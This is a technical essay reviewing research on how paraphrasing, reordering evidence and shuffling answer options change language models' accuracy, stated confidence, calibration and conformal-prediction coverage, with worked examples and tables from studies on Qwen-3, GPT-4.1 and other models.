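GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 94.4% and a mismatch rate of 4.9%. The differences between the larger thinking models are too small to be meaningful, since a rate of 2.1% is three problems. The results for the thinking versions also cover slightly fewer problems (113 instead of 129 for the smallest model), so they aren't exactly comparable with the others.

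Mismatches follow accuracy more closely than model size. Without thinking, the 8-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 4-billion-parameter one and had more mismatches. It is therefore unclear whether thinking makes a model less sensitive to wording or only more accurate, because a model that solves nearly every problem under every wording has few mismatches either way.

GSM8K is better for testing this because it has more problems and the models made more errors. Even if a model's result on the original wording were unrelated to its majority result on the paraphrases, the two would often match because most answers are right. The smallest model without thinking solved 62.7% of the originals and 60.3% by majority vote over the paraphrases. If the two results were unrelated, they would differ on 0.627 × 0.397 + 0.373 × 0.603 = 47% of problems. They actually differed on 17.7%, which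 is 37% of the expected rate. The last column of the next table gives this ratio for all six sizes, calculated from the published accuracies and rates of changed results.

| Qwen-3 size | Accuracy, original wording | Average loss on paraphrases, points | Mismatch rate | Mismatch relative to unrelated results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% → 84.0% | 4.4 → 5.6 | 17.7% → 12.5% | 37% → 46% |
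| 1.7 billion | 83.1% → 90.5% | 5.7 → 5.1 | 11.4% → 7.2% | 39% → 40% |
| 4 billion | 90.8% → 95.2% | 5.2 → 4.3 | 5.7% → 3.8% | 34% → 37% |
| 8 billion | 93.2% → 95.9% | 6.3 → 4.8 | 4.8% → 2.8% | 34% → 31% |
| 14 billion | 94.6% → 95.5% | 5.6 → 4.4 | 3.3% → 3.1% | 29% → 31% |
| 32 billion | 94.2% → 95.4% | 5.4 → 4.9 | 4.1% → 3.1% | 33% → 30% |

With thinking on, the mismatch rate fell at every size, but the ratio in the last column rose at four sizes and fell at two. Higher accuracy can explain most of the improvement. Size may bring a small gain beyond accuracy, since larger models have somewhat lower ratios than the two smallest, and GPT-4.1 has a ratio of 27% and a mismatch rate of 3.1%.

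Thinking made the smallest model's correct results more stable under rewording and its wrong results less stable. Without thinking, 16.0% of the problems it solved in the original wording became failures by majority vote over the paraphrases, compared with 7.6% with thinking. Of the problems it failed in the original wording, it solved 20.6% on the paraphrases without thinking and 37.9% with thinking. One would expect both changes if thinking raised the chance of success on each problem under all wordings.

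### What the five-point loss measures

Thinking raised the smallest model's accuracy by 21 points, while the average loss on paraphrases stayed near 5 points. Average loss is a poor measure of sensitivity to rewording, however, because gains and losses cancel. By majority vote, the smallest model without thinking went from right to wrong on 10.0% of all problems when they were paraphrased and from wrong to right on 7.7%, a net loss of 2.3 points.

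Faulty paraphrases could also produce a similar loss in every model. Human checkers disagreed with the automatic verdict on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs. If the paraphrase changed the problem's meaning in all of those pairs, a model that never made a mistake could lose up to 7.6 points. The 13 models all lost less than that, between 3.3 and 6.4 points. On MATH-500, the two thinking models that solved every original problem still lost about 3 points.

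A stricter filter supports the explanation that bad paraphrases cause mismatches, but only for strong models. When GPT-5 also had to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. The rate for the smallest Qwen-3 rose from 17.7% to 18.8%, so bad paraphrases can't be the main cause of its mismatches.

Faulty paraphrases matter even more when a model has to be right under every wording. If 5% of paraphrases are faulty, about 35% of problems with 8.4 paraphrases have at least one that is faulty. The paper gives two figures for the share of GSM8K problems that GPT-4.1 solved under every wording, 70.0% and 87.2%. The lower figure is probably right, because the higher one would leave mixed results on only 9.3% of problems, too few to produce the reported mode share of 94.7%.

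### Factual questions

Factual questions are another test, because thinking hardly changed accuracy on one set of them. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. Answers here can be labeled correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a mismatch may also mean that the model answered one wording and declined another.

| Qwen-3 size | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA mismatch | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA mismatch |
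|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.0% → 0.7% | 9.1% → 28.4% | 20.4% → 21.3% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 1.1% → 1.1% | 21.8% → 13.7% | 16.9% → 53.1% | 23.1% → 17.7% |
| 4 billion | 1.7% → 1.7% | 20.3% → 18.8% | 35.7% → 67.5% | 19.0% → 10.9% |
| 8 billion | 3.0% → 2.3% | 16.3% → 20.2% | 47.4% → 72.9% | 15.7% → 8.0% |
| 14 billion | 5.0% → 3.2% | 16.3% → 19.2% | 62.6% → 76.1% | 11.7% → 9.9% |
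| 32 billion | 4.2% → 3.8% | 15.0% → 20.5% | 65.2% → 81.8% | 13.7% → 9.5% |

Thinking made mismatches rarer on question sets where it raised accuracy. It didn't raise accuracy on SimpleQA, and mismatches there became more common in four of the six model sizes. Faghih and colleagues conclude that thinking improves both accuracy and consistency, but they averaged over four question sets, which hides the opposite result on SimpleQA.

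The largest increase came from the smallest model attempting more questions. Without thinking, it declined to answer 90% of the original SimpleQA questions, so its labels were nearly always the same. With thinking, it attempted 62% of them and got almost all of those wrong, and whether it attempted a question often depended on the wording. Declining to answer is a crude sign of low confidence, and thinking made that sign less stable in this model.

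Having models reword the questions themselves had a similar side effect. Faghih and colleagues prompted models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then give one answer. Qwen-3 8B's share of correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because it declined far fewer questions. They describe the method as an improvement for six of seven models, which is true only if a wrong answer is no worse than no answer.

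### Opinion questions

Opinion questions allow models to be compared without measuring accuracy. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 such questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. The models had to reply Yes, No or Neither, under settings meant to remove randomness. DeepSeek Reasoner, a reasoning model, and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to the phrasing.

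Alhetelah and Ahmad infer that alignment strategies and reasoning design matter more than model size. Their comparison of five models from different developers can't establish this, because the models also differ in training data, age and much else.

The experiment also measures answers, not confidence, so a model that gives Yes a probability of 0.51 under every wording looks as stable as one that gives it 0.99.

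### Base and tuned versions, with and without reasoning

No published study seems to have measured how much sampled confidence varies across rewordings in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. The nearest comparisons use token probabilities. *POSIX* (2024) measures how much rewording a prompt changes the log-likelihood of a given response. For most kinds of rewording, the instruction-tuned versions were more sensitive than their base models. The difference was largest in the OLMo family and smallest in Mistral.

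Tuned models have usually been trained on human preferences as well as instructions. To separate the two effects, *POSIX* tested Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B after training them on instructions alone. In most cases, these versions were more sensitive than the standard chat versions, so preference training is unlikely to be the main source of tuned models' extra sensitivity.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. It compares the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options under different paraphrases, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence was below 0.15 for models with pretraining only and above 1.0 for the instruction-tuned Dolly models. With two options and natural logarithms, changing one option's probability from 0.50 to about 0.75 gives a divergence of 0.15, and changing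 it to about 0.96 gives 1.0. But the divergence also exceeded 0.5 for a base version of Qwen, so the model family matters too.

Both results are consistent with Kim and Kang's finding that token probability shifted less between prompts in base models, and with the weaker agreement across languages in the small tuned Falcon and Mistral models. These findings don't show how sampled confidence behaves. Tuning can concentrate nearly all the probability on one answer, so that all ten samples for a given wording are identical. That answer may stay the same or change when the question is reworded.

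There also seems to be no study that reports how much one model's sampled confidence varies across rewordings with reasoning on and off. The closest experiment on a numerical score concerns images. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score how well a recorded action fulfils a written instruction, and reworded the instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to rewording and Claude Sonnet 4.6's more sensitive. Within each model family, larger models tended to be more sensitive. In forecasting, OpenAI's o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4o-mini, but the two models also had different prompts.

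Reasoning can also raise or lower the repeat baseline, which is how much answers vary when the wording stays the same. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025) put identical medical questions to two models three times. Thinking lowered the agreement between runs by 8.8% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. But in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested facts from Wikipedia, models trained to think answered the same question correctly more often when thinking was on. Measuring only the total variation could therefore make a change in random variation look like a change in sensitivity to wording.

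Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, about 2,150 facts with thinking on and off. Each question had a phrasing close to the Wikipedia text and a more natural one, and each model answered each phrasing eight times. In 104 statistical tests, they found no significant difference between the phrasings.

Those tests compared the distribution of results over all questions, so shifts on individual questions could cancel out. Eight answers per phrasing are also too few to measure the shift on a single question, since chance alone gives the difference between two phrasings a standard deviation of up to 0.25. But averaging the same answers over 2,150 facts could show how much of the variation comes from the phrasing, separately for each model and with thinking on and off.

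## Changing the order of evidence and answer options

Reordering is a cleaner test than paraphrasing or swapping synonyms because it keeps every word. If a doctor gives a model a patient's temperature, blood pressure and age, the model's estimate of the probability of an infection should not depend on their order.

Order sometimes carries meaning, though. "She took a tablet and got a headache" suggests a side effect, while "She got a headache and took a tablet" describes a remedy. A list of symptoms may start with the most important one, and "all of the above" only works as the last option. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the options of exam questions but left out one subject because its options were fixed combinations.

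### From phrases to states

In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Matthew Dixon tested reordering on a score built from token probabilities. The score gives a probability to each of a few possible states, such as "urgent" or "routine" for a patient. It takes four steps:

1. The researcher lists the states and decides which phrases express each one. "Urgent review" and "immediate escalation" both mean urgent.
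2. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of each whole phrase. In Dixon's example these are 0.45 and 0.15 for the two urgent phrases, 0.25 for "routine follow-up", 0.10 for "insufficient information" and 0.05 for everything else.
3. Adding up synonyms gives urgent 0.60. Dividing by 0.95, the total for the three states, gives 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11.
4. A formula fitted to other cases, for which the right probabilities are known, turns these into the final estimate, such as 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01.

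The pooled probabilities still depend on the prompt, but Dixon proves a limit on how much. Let $d$ be the largest difference in probability that two wordings produce for any set of responses, and let the total probability of the listed states be at least $m_0$ under both wordings. Then the probability of any state or group of states after step 3 differs between the wordings by at most $2d/m_0$. With $d = 0.01$, the limit is 0.02 if $m_0 = 1$ and 0.10 if $m_0 = 0.2$.

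Step 4 accounts for much of the improvement. In simulated cases, the uncertainty in the raw phrase probabilities had no correlation with the true uncertainty (−0.001). After step 4, the correlation was 0.742.

### Evidence before or after the definitions

The simulated cases had three states, whose exact probabilities followed from the rules that generated the data. The models were GPT-4.1-mini and one listed in the paper as GPT-4.0-mini, evidently GPT-4o-mini judging by the version date. Dixon measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The average error on 100 new cases was just under 0.04 for both models. With two states and natural logarithms, giving a state a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.36 produces roughly the same divergence.

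For the test of wording, Dixon used 24 cases, ran each version twice and counted how often the estimate stayed within a margin chosen in advance:

| Change | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | 70.8% | 81.3% |

If each percentage covers 48 runs, the paraphrase moved the estimate too far in 3 runs with the first model and none with the second, while the reordering did so in 14 and 9 runs, respectively. Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would have affected the paraphrases too, and variation between repeat runs accounted for less than 2% of the squared error in the main experiment.

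The size of the effect is much less certain. The paper does not give the margin, so the rates show how often the estimate moved too far but not how far it moved. Also, two runs of the same case are not independent. If they always agree, the 70.8% is based on 24 observations and has a 95% interval from about 51% to 85%.

The reordering moved the evidence as a block, without shuffling the individual pieces. These models process text from left to right, so when the evidence comes first, they process it before any definition of what it is evidence for. That may explain the shift, but the experiment doesn't test it. Kim and Kang found only a small effect from moving the word "Answer:", but that word contains no evidence.

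Dixon also checked that the estimate responds when the evidence itself changes. Leaving evidence out raised the error by 0.173 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.200 for GPT-4o-mini, four to five times the usual error. When he replaced one observation with a contradictory one, the estimate moved in the right direction in 95.8% and 100% of runs. This test had only 12 cases per model and was fairly easy, because the replacement was always the one that changed the correct probabilities most. Contradictory evidence moved the response probabilities by 0.174 and 0.258, compared with 0.047 and 0.072 for an irrelevant administrative sentence.

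### Shuffling the evidence itself

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tests whether the order of clinical findings affects a model's diagnosis. Models received the findings one at a time, in the original order and in up to four others. Reordering changed 29.0% to 52.9% of the final outcomes, depending on the model. Those figures include runs in which the model gave its diagnosis before it had all the findings, so the original and reordered runs did not always use the same evidence.

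When paired runs reached the same point with the same findings, their two sets of probabilities diverged by an average of 0.009 to 0.044 across models, excluding one model with only seven usable cases. Even so, 6.2% to 20.6% of these pairs ended in different outcomes. The paper describes the probabilities as similar, which fits a divergence of 0.009 better than one of 0.044. With two possible diagnoses, a divergence of 0.009 is roughly what results when the probability of one moves from 0.57 to 0.43, and 0.044 when it moves from 0.65 to 0.35, and either shift is enough to change which diagnosis ranks first.

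One remedy is to average the probability over several orders. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) reports that this improves yes-or-no judgements about whether a set of passages supports an answer, in a test with 3,059 items and 16 orders of each. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that, in a test of the same size, averaging lowered the log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) by 0.104 per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. That is like multiplying the probability of the correct answer by 1.11 and 1.01, respectively.

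The gain itself is no surprise. If $q_1, \dots, q_m$ are the probabilities of the correct answer under $m$ orders, then

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i q_i\Bigr) \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \bigl(-\log q_i\bigr)$$

always holds, and the two sides are equal only if all the orders agree. The size of the gain is therefore a measure of how much they disagree, and Qwen's probabilities depended much more on the order than Llama's.

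### A preference for a letter or for a position

In multiple-choice questions, a model may favour the first position or the letter A. These preferences are hard to tell apart because the first option is normally labelled A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid option D, but could not determine whether they avoid the letter or the last position.

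Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated them. They first measured the combined effect in 20 models of that time. On the MMLU exam questions, the 30-billion-parameter Llama scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest with the correct answer at C (74.2%) and lowest with it at D (60.9%).

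They then changed the letters. If the options carry the labels B, D, A and C from top to bottom, or some other random sequence, a preference for the first position no longer benefits any particular letter. If the options have no letters at all, only a preference for a position can remain. The table gives the standard deviation of GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy across the four places where the correct answer can be:

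| Options | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|
| Letters in the usual order | 5.5 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 |
| No letters | 1.0 |

The preference was mostly for letters, but not in every model. Removing the letters made Llama-2 70B's accuracy slightly more uneven on two of three question sets. Removing them also changes the task, because the model has to write out the option instead of giving its letter, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the letters.

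*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that reordering the answer options or moving the correct answer changed scores on a set of difficult science questions, in most cases by more than 5 points.

### Averaging over option orders

Suppose a model would give Canberra 0.5, Sydney 0.3, and Melbourne and Perth 0.1 each if letters had no influence, but doubles the weight of whichever option has the letter A. Rotating the options so that each city has each letter once gives these probabilities:

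| City at A | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sydney | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Melbourne | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Perth | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model answers Sydney when Sydney is at A, and Canberra otherwise. The average is close to the probabilities without the letter effect because every city has the advantage once. Averaging the logarithms and rescaling would recover those probabilities exactly in this example. Using only the first order would give a confidence of 0.67 in Canberra, compared with 0.49 after averaging.

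Averaging a model's probabilities over different option orders tends to lower its confidence. In the four orders, the model's confidence in the option it chooses in each is 0.67, 0.46, 0.45 and 0.45. The mean of these is 0.51, and no option's average probability can exceed that. Confidence falls further when the answer changes more often between orders. A model that always gives 0.97 to the letter A looks very confident in every order, but its average for each option is 0.25. Zheng and colleagues found that averaging flattened the probabilities of real models in this way and changed even some answers given with high confidence.

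Running each question in four orders takes four times as much computation as running it in one. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimated the preference for each letter from a small share of the questions (such as 5%), then divided the probabilities for the remaining questions by that estimate. In the example, the estimate would be 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each other letter. Dividing the first row by these estimates and rescaling gives 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 from a single order. This works only to the extent that the preference is the same for all questions.

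### Which answers change

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, compared the two remedies on 41 versions of open models and 12 question sets. They start from the fact that an answer that stays with the same option lands on each letter once during a full rotation. Only changing answers can make the choice of letters uneven, so

$$\text{unevenness over all questions} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{unevenness over changing questions}$$

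where the flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes, and unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A model that changes 40% of its answers with an unevenness of 0.05 gets the same total, 0.02, as one that changes 10% with an unevenness of 0.20.

Dividing out the letter preference mainly reduced the second factor, and almost all of the changing answers still changed. Combining each order with its reverse made about a third of the changing answers stable, but some of these were now always the same wrong option.

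More accurate models had much lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.95). Within a question set, answers changed mostly where the top two options had similar probabilities. The gap between those two probabilities, measured in one order, distinguished questions whose answers changed from those whose answers stayed the same, with a median AUROC of 0.85. Token probabilities from a single order can therefore help identify answers that may depend on the order.

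Low confidence is an imperfect warning that an answer will change when the order does. *Maya a1* (2026) tests a specialised decision model, which chooses among options without writing text. Reordering changed its answers on 54% of questions in the third with the lowest average confidence, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the highest. A confidence-weighted vote over about four orders raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), which also covers decision models, reports that the share of uncertain questions rose from 7% with two options to 24% with twenty.

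### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Xi and colleagues measured the effect of option order on confidence itself, with a repeat baseline. Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers, received 1,502 MMLU questions in four orders, five times each. The researchers recorded its stated confidence and the score of a trained probe applied between the reasoning and the answer. For each question, they calculated the variance of the average scores in the four orders and subtracted the part expected from chance. They then averaged over questions and took the square root:

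| Model and questions | Stated confidence, order | Stated confidence, repeats | Probe, order | Probe, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro (ten options, two orders) | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.098 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU | 0.011 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.080 |

Both scores varied more between identical prompts than between orders. The true effect of order may be even smaller than estimated, because the formula replaces negative results for single questions with zero. Assuming normally distributed scores, the formula would give roughly 0.01 for Qwen's stated confidence on MMLU and 0.02 for the probe even if order had no effect.

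Stated confidence is steady here because it is close to 0.9 for nearly every answer, including those that change with the order:

| Qwen3-14B on MMLU | Same answer in all orders, correct | Answer depends on order | Same answer in all orders, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 42.0% | 4.4% |
| Stated confidence | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Trained probe | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

A user who saw only one order would see a confidence of 0.85 for answers that were right less than half the time. The probe's score varied more between orders but was much lower for these answers. Neither score identified the mistakes that the model repeated in every order.

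Xi and colleagues then trained Qwen's base version to state the probe's score as its own confidence. The new stated confidence changed twice as much when the options were reordered (0.036), but it ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.854 compared with 0.729.

These experiments do not compare the same model with and without reasoning. Experiments that do have mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the standard deviation of GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy across answer letters only from 5.5 to 4.5 points. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), reasoning strengthened the position preference of three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and reversed that of Qwen 3 8B.

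*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten items. Writing out its reasoning reduced Qwen3's bias towards the first position slightly, by 0.49 decibels. If the decibels refer to odds, as is usual for evidence, that is the difference between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.53.

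## Whether calibration curves hold when questions are reworded

Qwen3-14B's stated confidence barely changed when Xi and colleagues reordered the answer options, but it was far too high for the answers that depended on the order. Conversely, a score can be perfectly calibrated under every wording and still change a lot on individual questions, as the example of 400 questions in the first section showed.

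### Averaging two calibrated scores

Suppose a model gives the same answers to 100 questions under wordings A and B. The questions fall into four groups of 25:

| Group | Correct answers | Confidence, wording A | Confidence, wording B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 of 25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 15 of 25 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 15 of 25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5 of 25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

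Suppose a model answers 100 questions under two wordings. Under wording A, it gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.8, and 40 of them are correct. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.4, and 20 of them are correct. Under wording B, 25 questions move from 0.8 to 0.4 and another 25 move from 0.4 to 0.8, but the number of correct answers at each level stays the same. The expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore zero under both wordings, even though confidence changes by 0.4 on half the questions.

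Averaging the two scores improves the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18 but raises the ECE from 0 to 0.10. The ECE rises because all the answers scored 0.8 are now correct, while only 20% of those scored 0.4 are.

The Brier score improves because of an identity that holds for any two scores $a$ and $b$ of the same answer with outcome $y$:

$$\Bigl(\tfrac{a+b}{2}-y\Bigr)^2 = \tfrac12(a-y)^2+\tfrac12(b-y)^2-\tfrac14(a-b)^2$$

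The last term is the gain from averaging. In the example, it is ¼ × 0.16 = 0.04 on half the questions, or 0.02 overall. With more than two wordings, the gain is the squared spread, averaged over questions. If the spread were 0.05 on every question, averaging would improve the Brier score by only 0.0025, so it helps little when confidence scores are already fairly steady.

The ECE gets worse because averaging the scores doesn't account for the evidence that agreement between the wordings provides. A score of 0.8 under wording A is right on average across groups 1 and 2. If wording B also gives 0.8, the question must belong to group 1, so confidence should rise to 1, but the average stays at 0.8. Similarly, two scores of 0.4 should lower confidence to 0.2.

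This happens whenever two calibrated scores disagree. If $a$ is calibrated, the mean of $ay$ equals the mean of $a^2$, and the same holds for $b$. For their average $m$ it follows that

$$\text{mean of } m(y-m) = \tfrac14\,\text{mean of }(a-b)^2$$

A calibrated score would make the left side zero, so $m$ can be calibrated only if $a$ and $b$ agree on every question. Otherwise $m$ is underconfident, meaning its high scores tend to be too low and its low scores too high. Recalibration fixes this. In the example, replacing 0.8 with 1 and 0.4 with 0.2 brings the ECE back to zero and lowers the Brier score further, to 0.16.

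In practice, models' confidence scores are more often too high than too low. Averaging them over different wordings of a question does little to correct this, because it leaves the mean confidence in a given set of answers unchanged.

### When accuracy falls and confidence does not

A calibration curve shifts if rewording makes a model less accurate without making it less confident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right. If it gets only 75 right after the questions are paraphrased, and its confidence stays at 0.8, it is now overconfident by 0.05.

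Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues ran the largest test of accuracy in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, keeping the answer options in the same order. They then tested 34 models, most of them open and instruction-tuned. On average, a model gave more than one answer across the six wordings on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

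To measure how rewording affects accuracy, Lunardi and colleagues built 1,000 versions of each benchmark, picking one of six wordings at random for every question. On the MMLU exam questions, 28 models had original benchmark scores above the middle half of their scores on these versions, 5 had scores within it and 1 had a score below it. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. Mahaut and colleagues similarly found that AUPRC was stable across sets of paraphrased facts. In both studies, results on single items changed even though these overall measures were stable.

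These counts are a poor measure of how far accuracy fell. Chance differences between the 1,000 versions mostly cancel out over about 14,000 questions. Even if a model's correctness varied with the wording on a fifth of the questions, the standard deviation across versions would be at most 0.2 percentage points, so a fall of a few tenths of a point would put a model among the 28.

The paper gives no overall figure for the fall in accuracy. Mean accuracy over all models was 0.54 on both the first and fifth paraphrases. On the original questions, it works out to 0.59 if every benchmark counts equally, but 0.55 if every question does. The average loss could therefore be about 5 points or less than 1. The higher figure would be close to the losses that Faghih and colleagues found on paraphrased GSM8K problems.

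Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models have memorised parts of the older benchmarks and do worse when the familiar wording changes. On the older benchmarks, more models did worse after rewording, but the correlation was only −0.33 across six benchmarks and was not significant.

Faulty paraphrases are at least as good an explanation. GPT-4o mini wrote them, with instructions to complete any sentence fragment in a natural way. In HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, the task is to choose the best continuation of an unfinished passage, so completing the passage can change which option fits. Nobody checked the paraphrases by hand. The paper cites as evidence of their quality that the number of different answers grows as more paraphrases are added, but that number can't fall even if the paraphrases are faulty.

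Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, those that kept the same answer across wordings more often tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (0.79). Six of the small models had almost identical accuracy on every benchmark, between 0.22 and 0.27. This would happen if they picked the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent but no better than guessing.

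Lunardi and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, so their results cannot show whether calibration changed. Obadinma and Zhu measured both for GPT-3.5-turbo and found that altered film reviews made it about 10 points more overconfident. Ordinary paraphrases are not designed to mislead a model, so they should worsen calibration much less.

### When confidence moves and accuracy does not

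The calibration curve can also shift in another way. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* had seven models sort sentences from medical abstracts into four classes: a direct causal claim, a conditional one, a correlation or no relationship. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each sentence, bringing the total to 18,366.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | ECE, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
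| Pythia 1.4B | 24.5% | 24.9% | 0.07 |
| Pythia 7B | 24.9% | 25.2% | 0.13 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 23.1% | 0.15 |
| GPT-J 6B | 16.9% | 17.7% | 0.15 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 24.0% | 0.36 |
| Dolly 12B | 20.2% | 21.5% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 33.9% | 32.6% | 0.49 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but the models' uncertainty changed in all three Pythia and both Dolly models. The paper measures uncertainty as the entropy of the four class probabilities, which is 0 for complete certainty and 1.39 when all four are equal.

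With so many sentences, even a tiny change is statistically significant. The largest change was in Pythia 1.4B, at 0.88 standard deviations, or about 0.04 on the scale up to 1.39, compared with about 0.01 in Pythia 7B. It is unclear whether paraphrasing raised or lowered uncertainty. According to the paper's text, paraphrases made the Pythia models more uncertain, but in the table of test results the 7B model has the opposite sign to the other two, so the effect can't have gone the same way in all three.

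If confidence changes and accuracy does not, the gap between them must change. We can't tell whether the calibration curves moved noticeably, because the ECE pools original and paraphrased sentences, with five paraphrases for every original. The curve for the originals could differ substantially from the curve for the paraphrases and hardly affect the pooled ECE.

The experiment is also a poor test of whether rewording lowers accuracy, because a model that guesses among four classes is right 25% of the time under any wording. The Pythia models' low ECE reflects this guessing, since they gave their chosen class a probability of only about 0.30 to 0.35. Dolly, which is Pythia with instruction tuning, was no more accurate but far more confident. The difference in confidence between the tuned and untuned versions was much larger than any effect of the paraphrases.

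### Answer sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction avoids the need for a calibrated score. Instead of one answer with a confidence, it gives the user a set of answers, built so that the set contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether that rate survives rewording. For a multiple-choice question, the standard method works as follows:

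1. The experimenter takes questions with known answers that the score has not been trained on, called the calibration set. Xin and colleagues used 3,000 per benchmark.
2. For each question, the experimenter records how badly the correct option did, for example 1 minus its token probability.
3. The 3,000 values are sorted from smallest to largest, and the 2,701st becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
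4. For a new question, the set includes every option with a value of at most 0.85, which means a probability of at least 0.15. If Canberra has 0.70, Sydney 0.20, Melbourne 0.06 and Perth 0.04, the set is Canberra and Sydney.

The guarantee depends on the new question being no different in kind from the 3,000 questions whose values were recorded. If that is true, the value for its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 3,001 ranks, so the chance that it is among the lowest 2,701 is 2,701/3,001, or 90.0%. This condition is called exchangeability, which means that all orders of the 3,001 questions are equally probable.

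The argument holds even if the probabilities are uncalibrated or not sensible. A bad score makes the sets larger but doesn't lower coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the correct answer. Coverage therefore has to be read together with the average set size, because sets that include every option have 100% coverage but are useless.

The guarantee holds on average over questions, so two wordings of one question can get different sets, just as confidence could differ among the four groups above despite perfect calibration.

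### Coverage in three settings

Xin and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on five general benchmarks, each with six options per question, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". They compared results when all questions kept their original wording, when a language model reworded all of them, and when it reworded only the test questions. The last setting is the realistic one for a developer who sets the threshold on a published benchmark and then releases the system to users who word questions in their own way.

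These are averages over the five benchmarks, calculated from the published results. Each cell gives coverage (target 90%), then set size.

| Score | Original | All reworded | Only test questions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one wording | 90.1%, 2.27 | 90.5%, 2.47 | 89.6%, 2.38 |
| Token probability, average over six paraphrases | 90.4%, 2.39 | 90.1%, 2.45 | 86.9%, 2.11 |
| Trained probe, average over six paraphrases | 92.1%, 1.46 | 90.5%, 1.45 | 93.5%, 1.57 |

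With 3,000 calibration and 3,000 test questions, coverage varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on one benchmark and about 0.35 points for the average of five. The 86.9% is far outside what this variation would produce.

(The token probabilities in the table enter as logarithms. For one wording, 1 minus the probability should produce the same sets, since it ranks all the options in the same order. On a dialogue benchmark, however, it gave sets of 5.72 options instead of 3.38. Presumably many correct options had probabilities so near zero that 1 minus the probability came out as exactly 1.)

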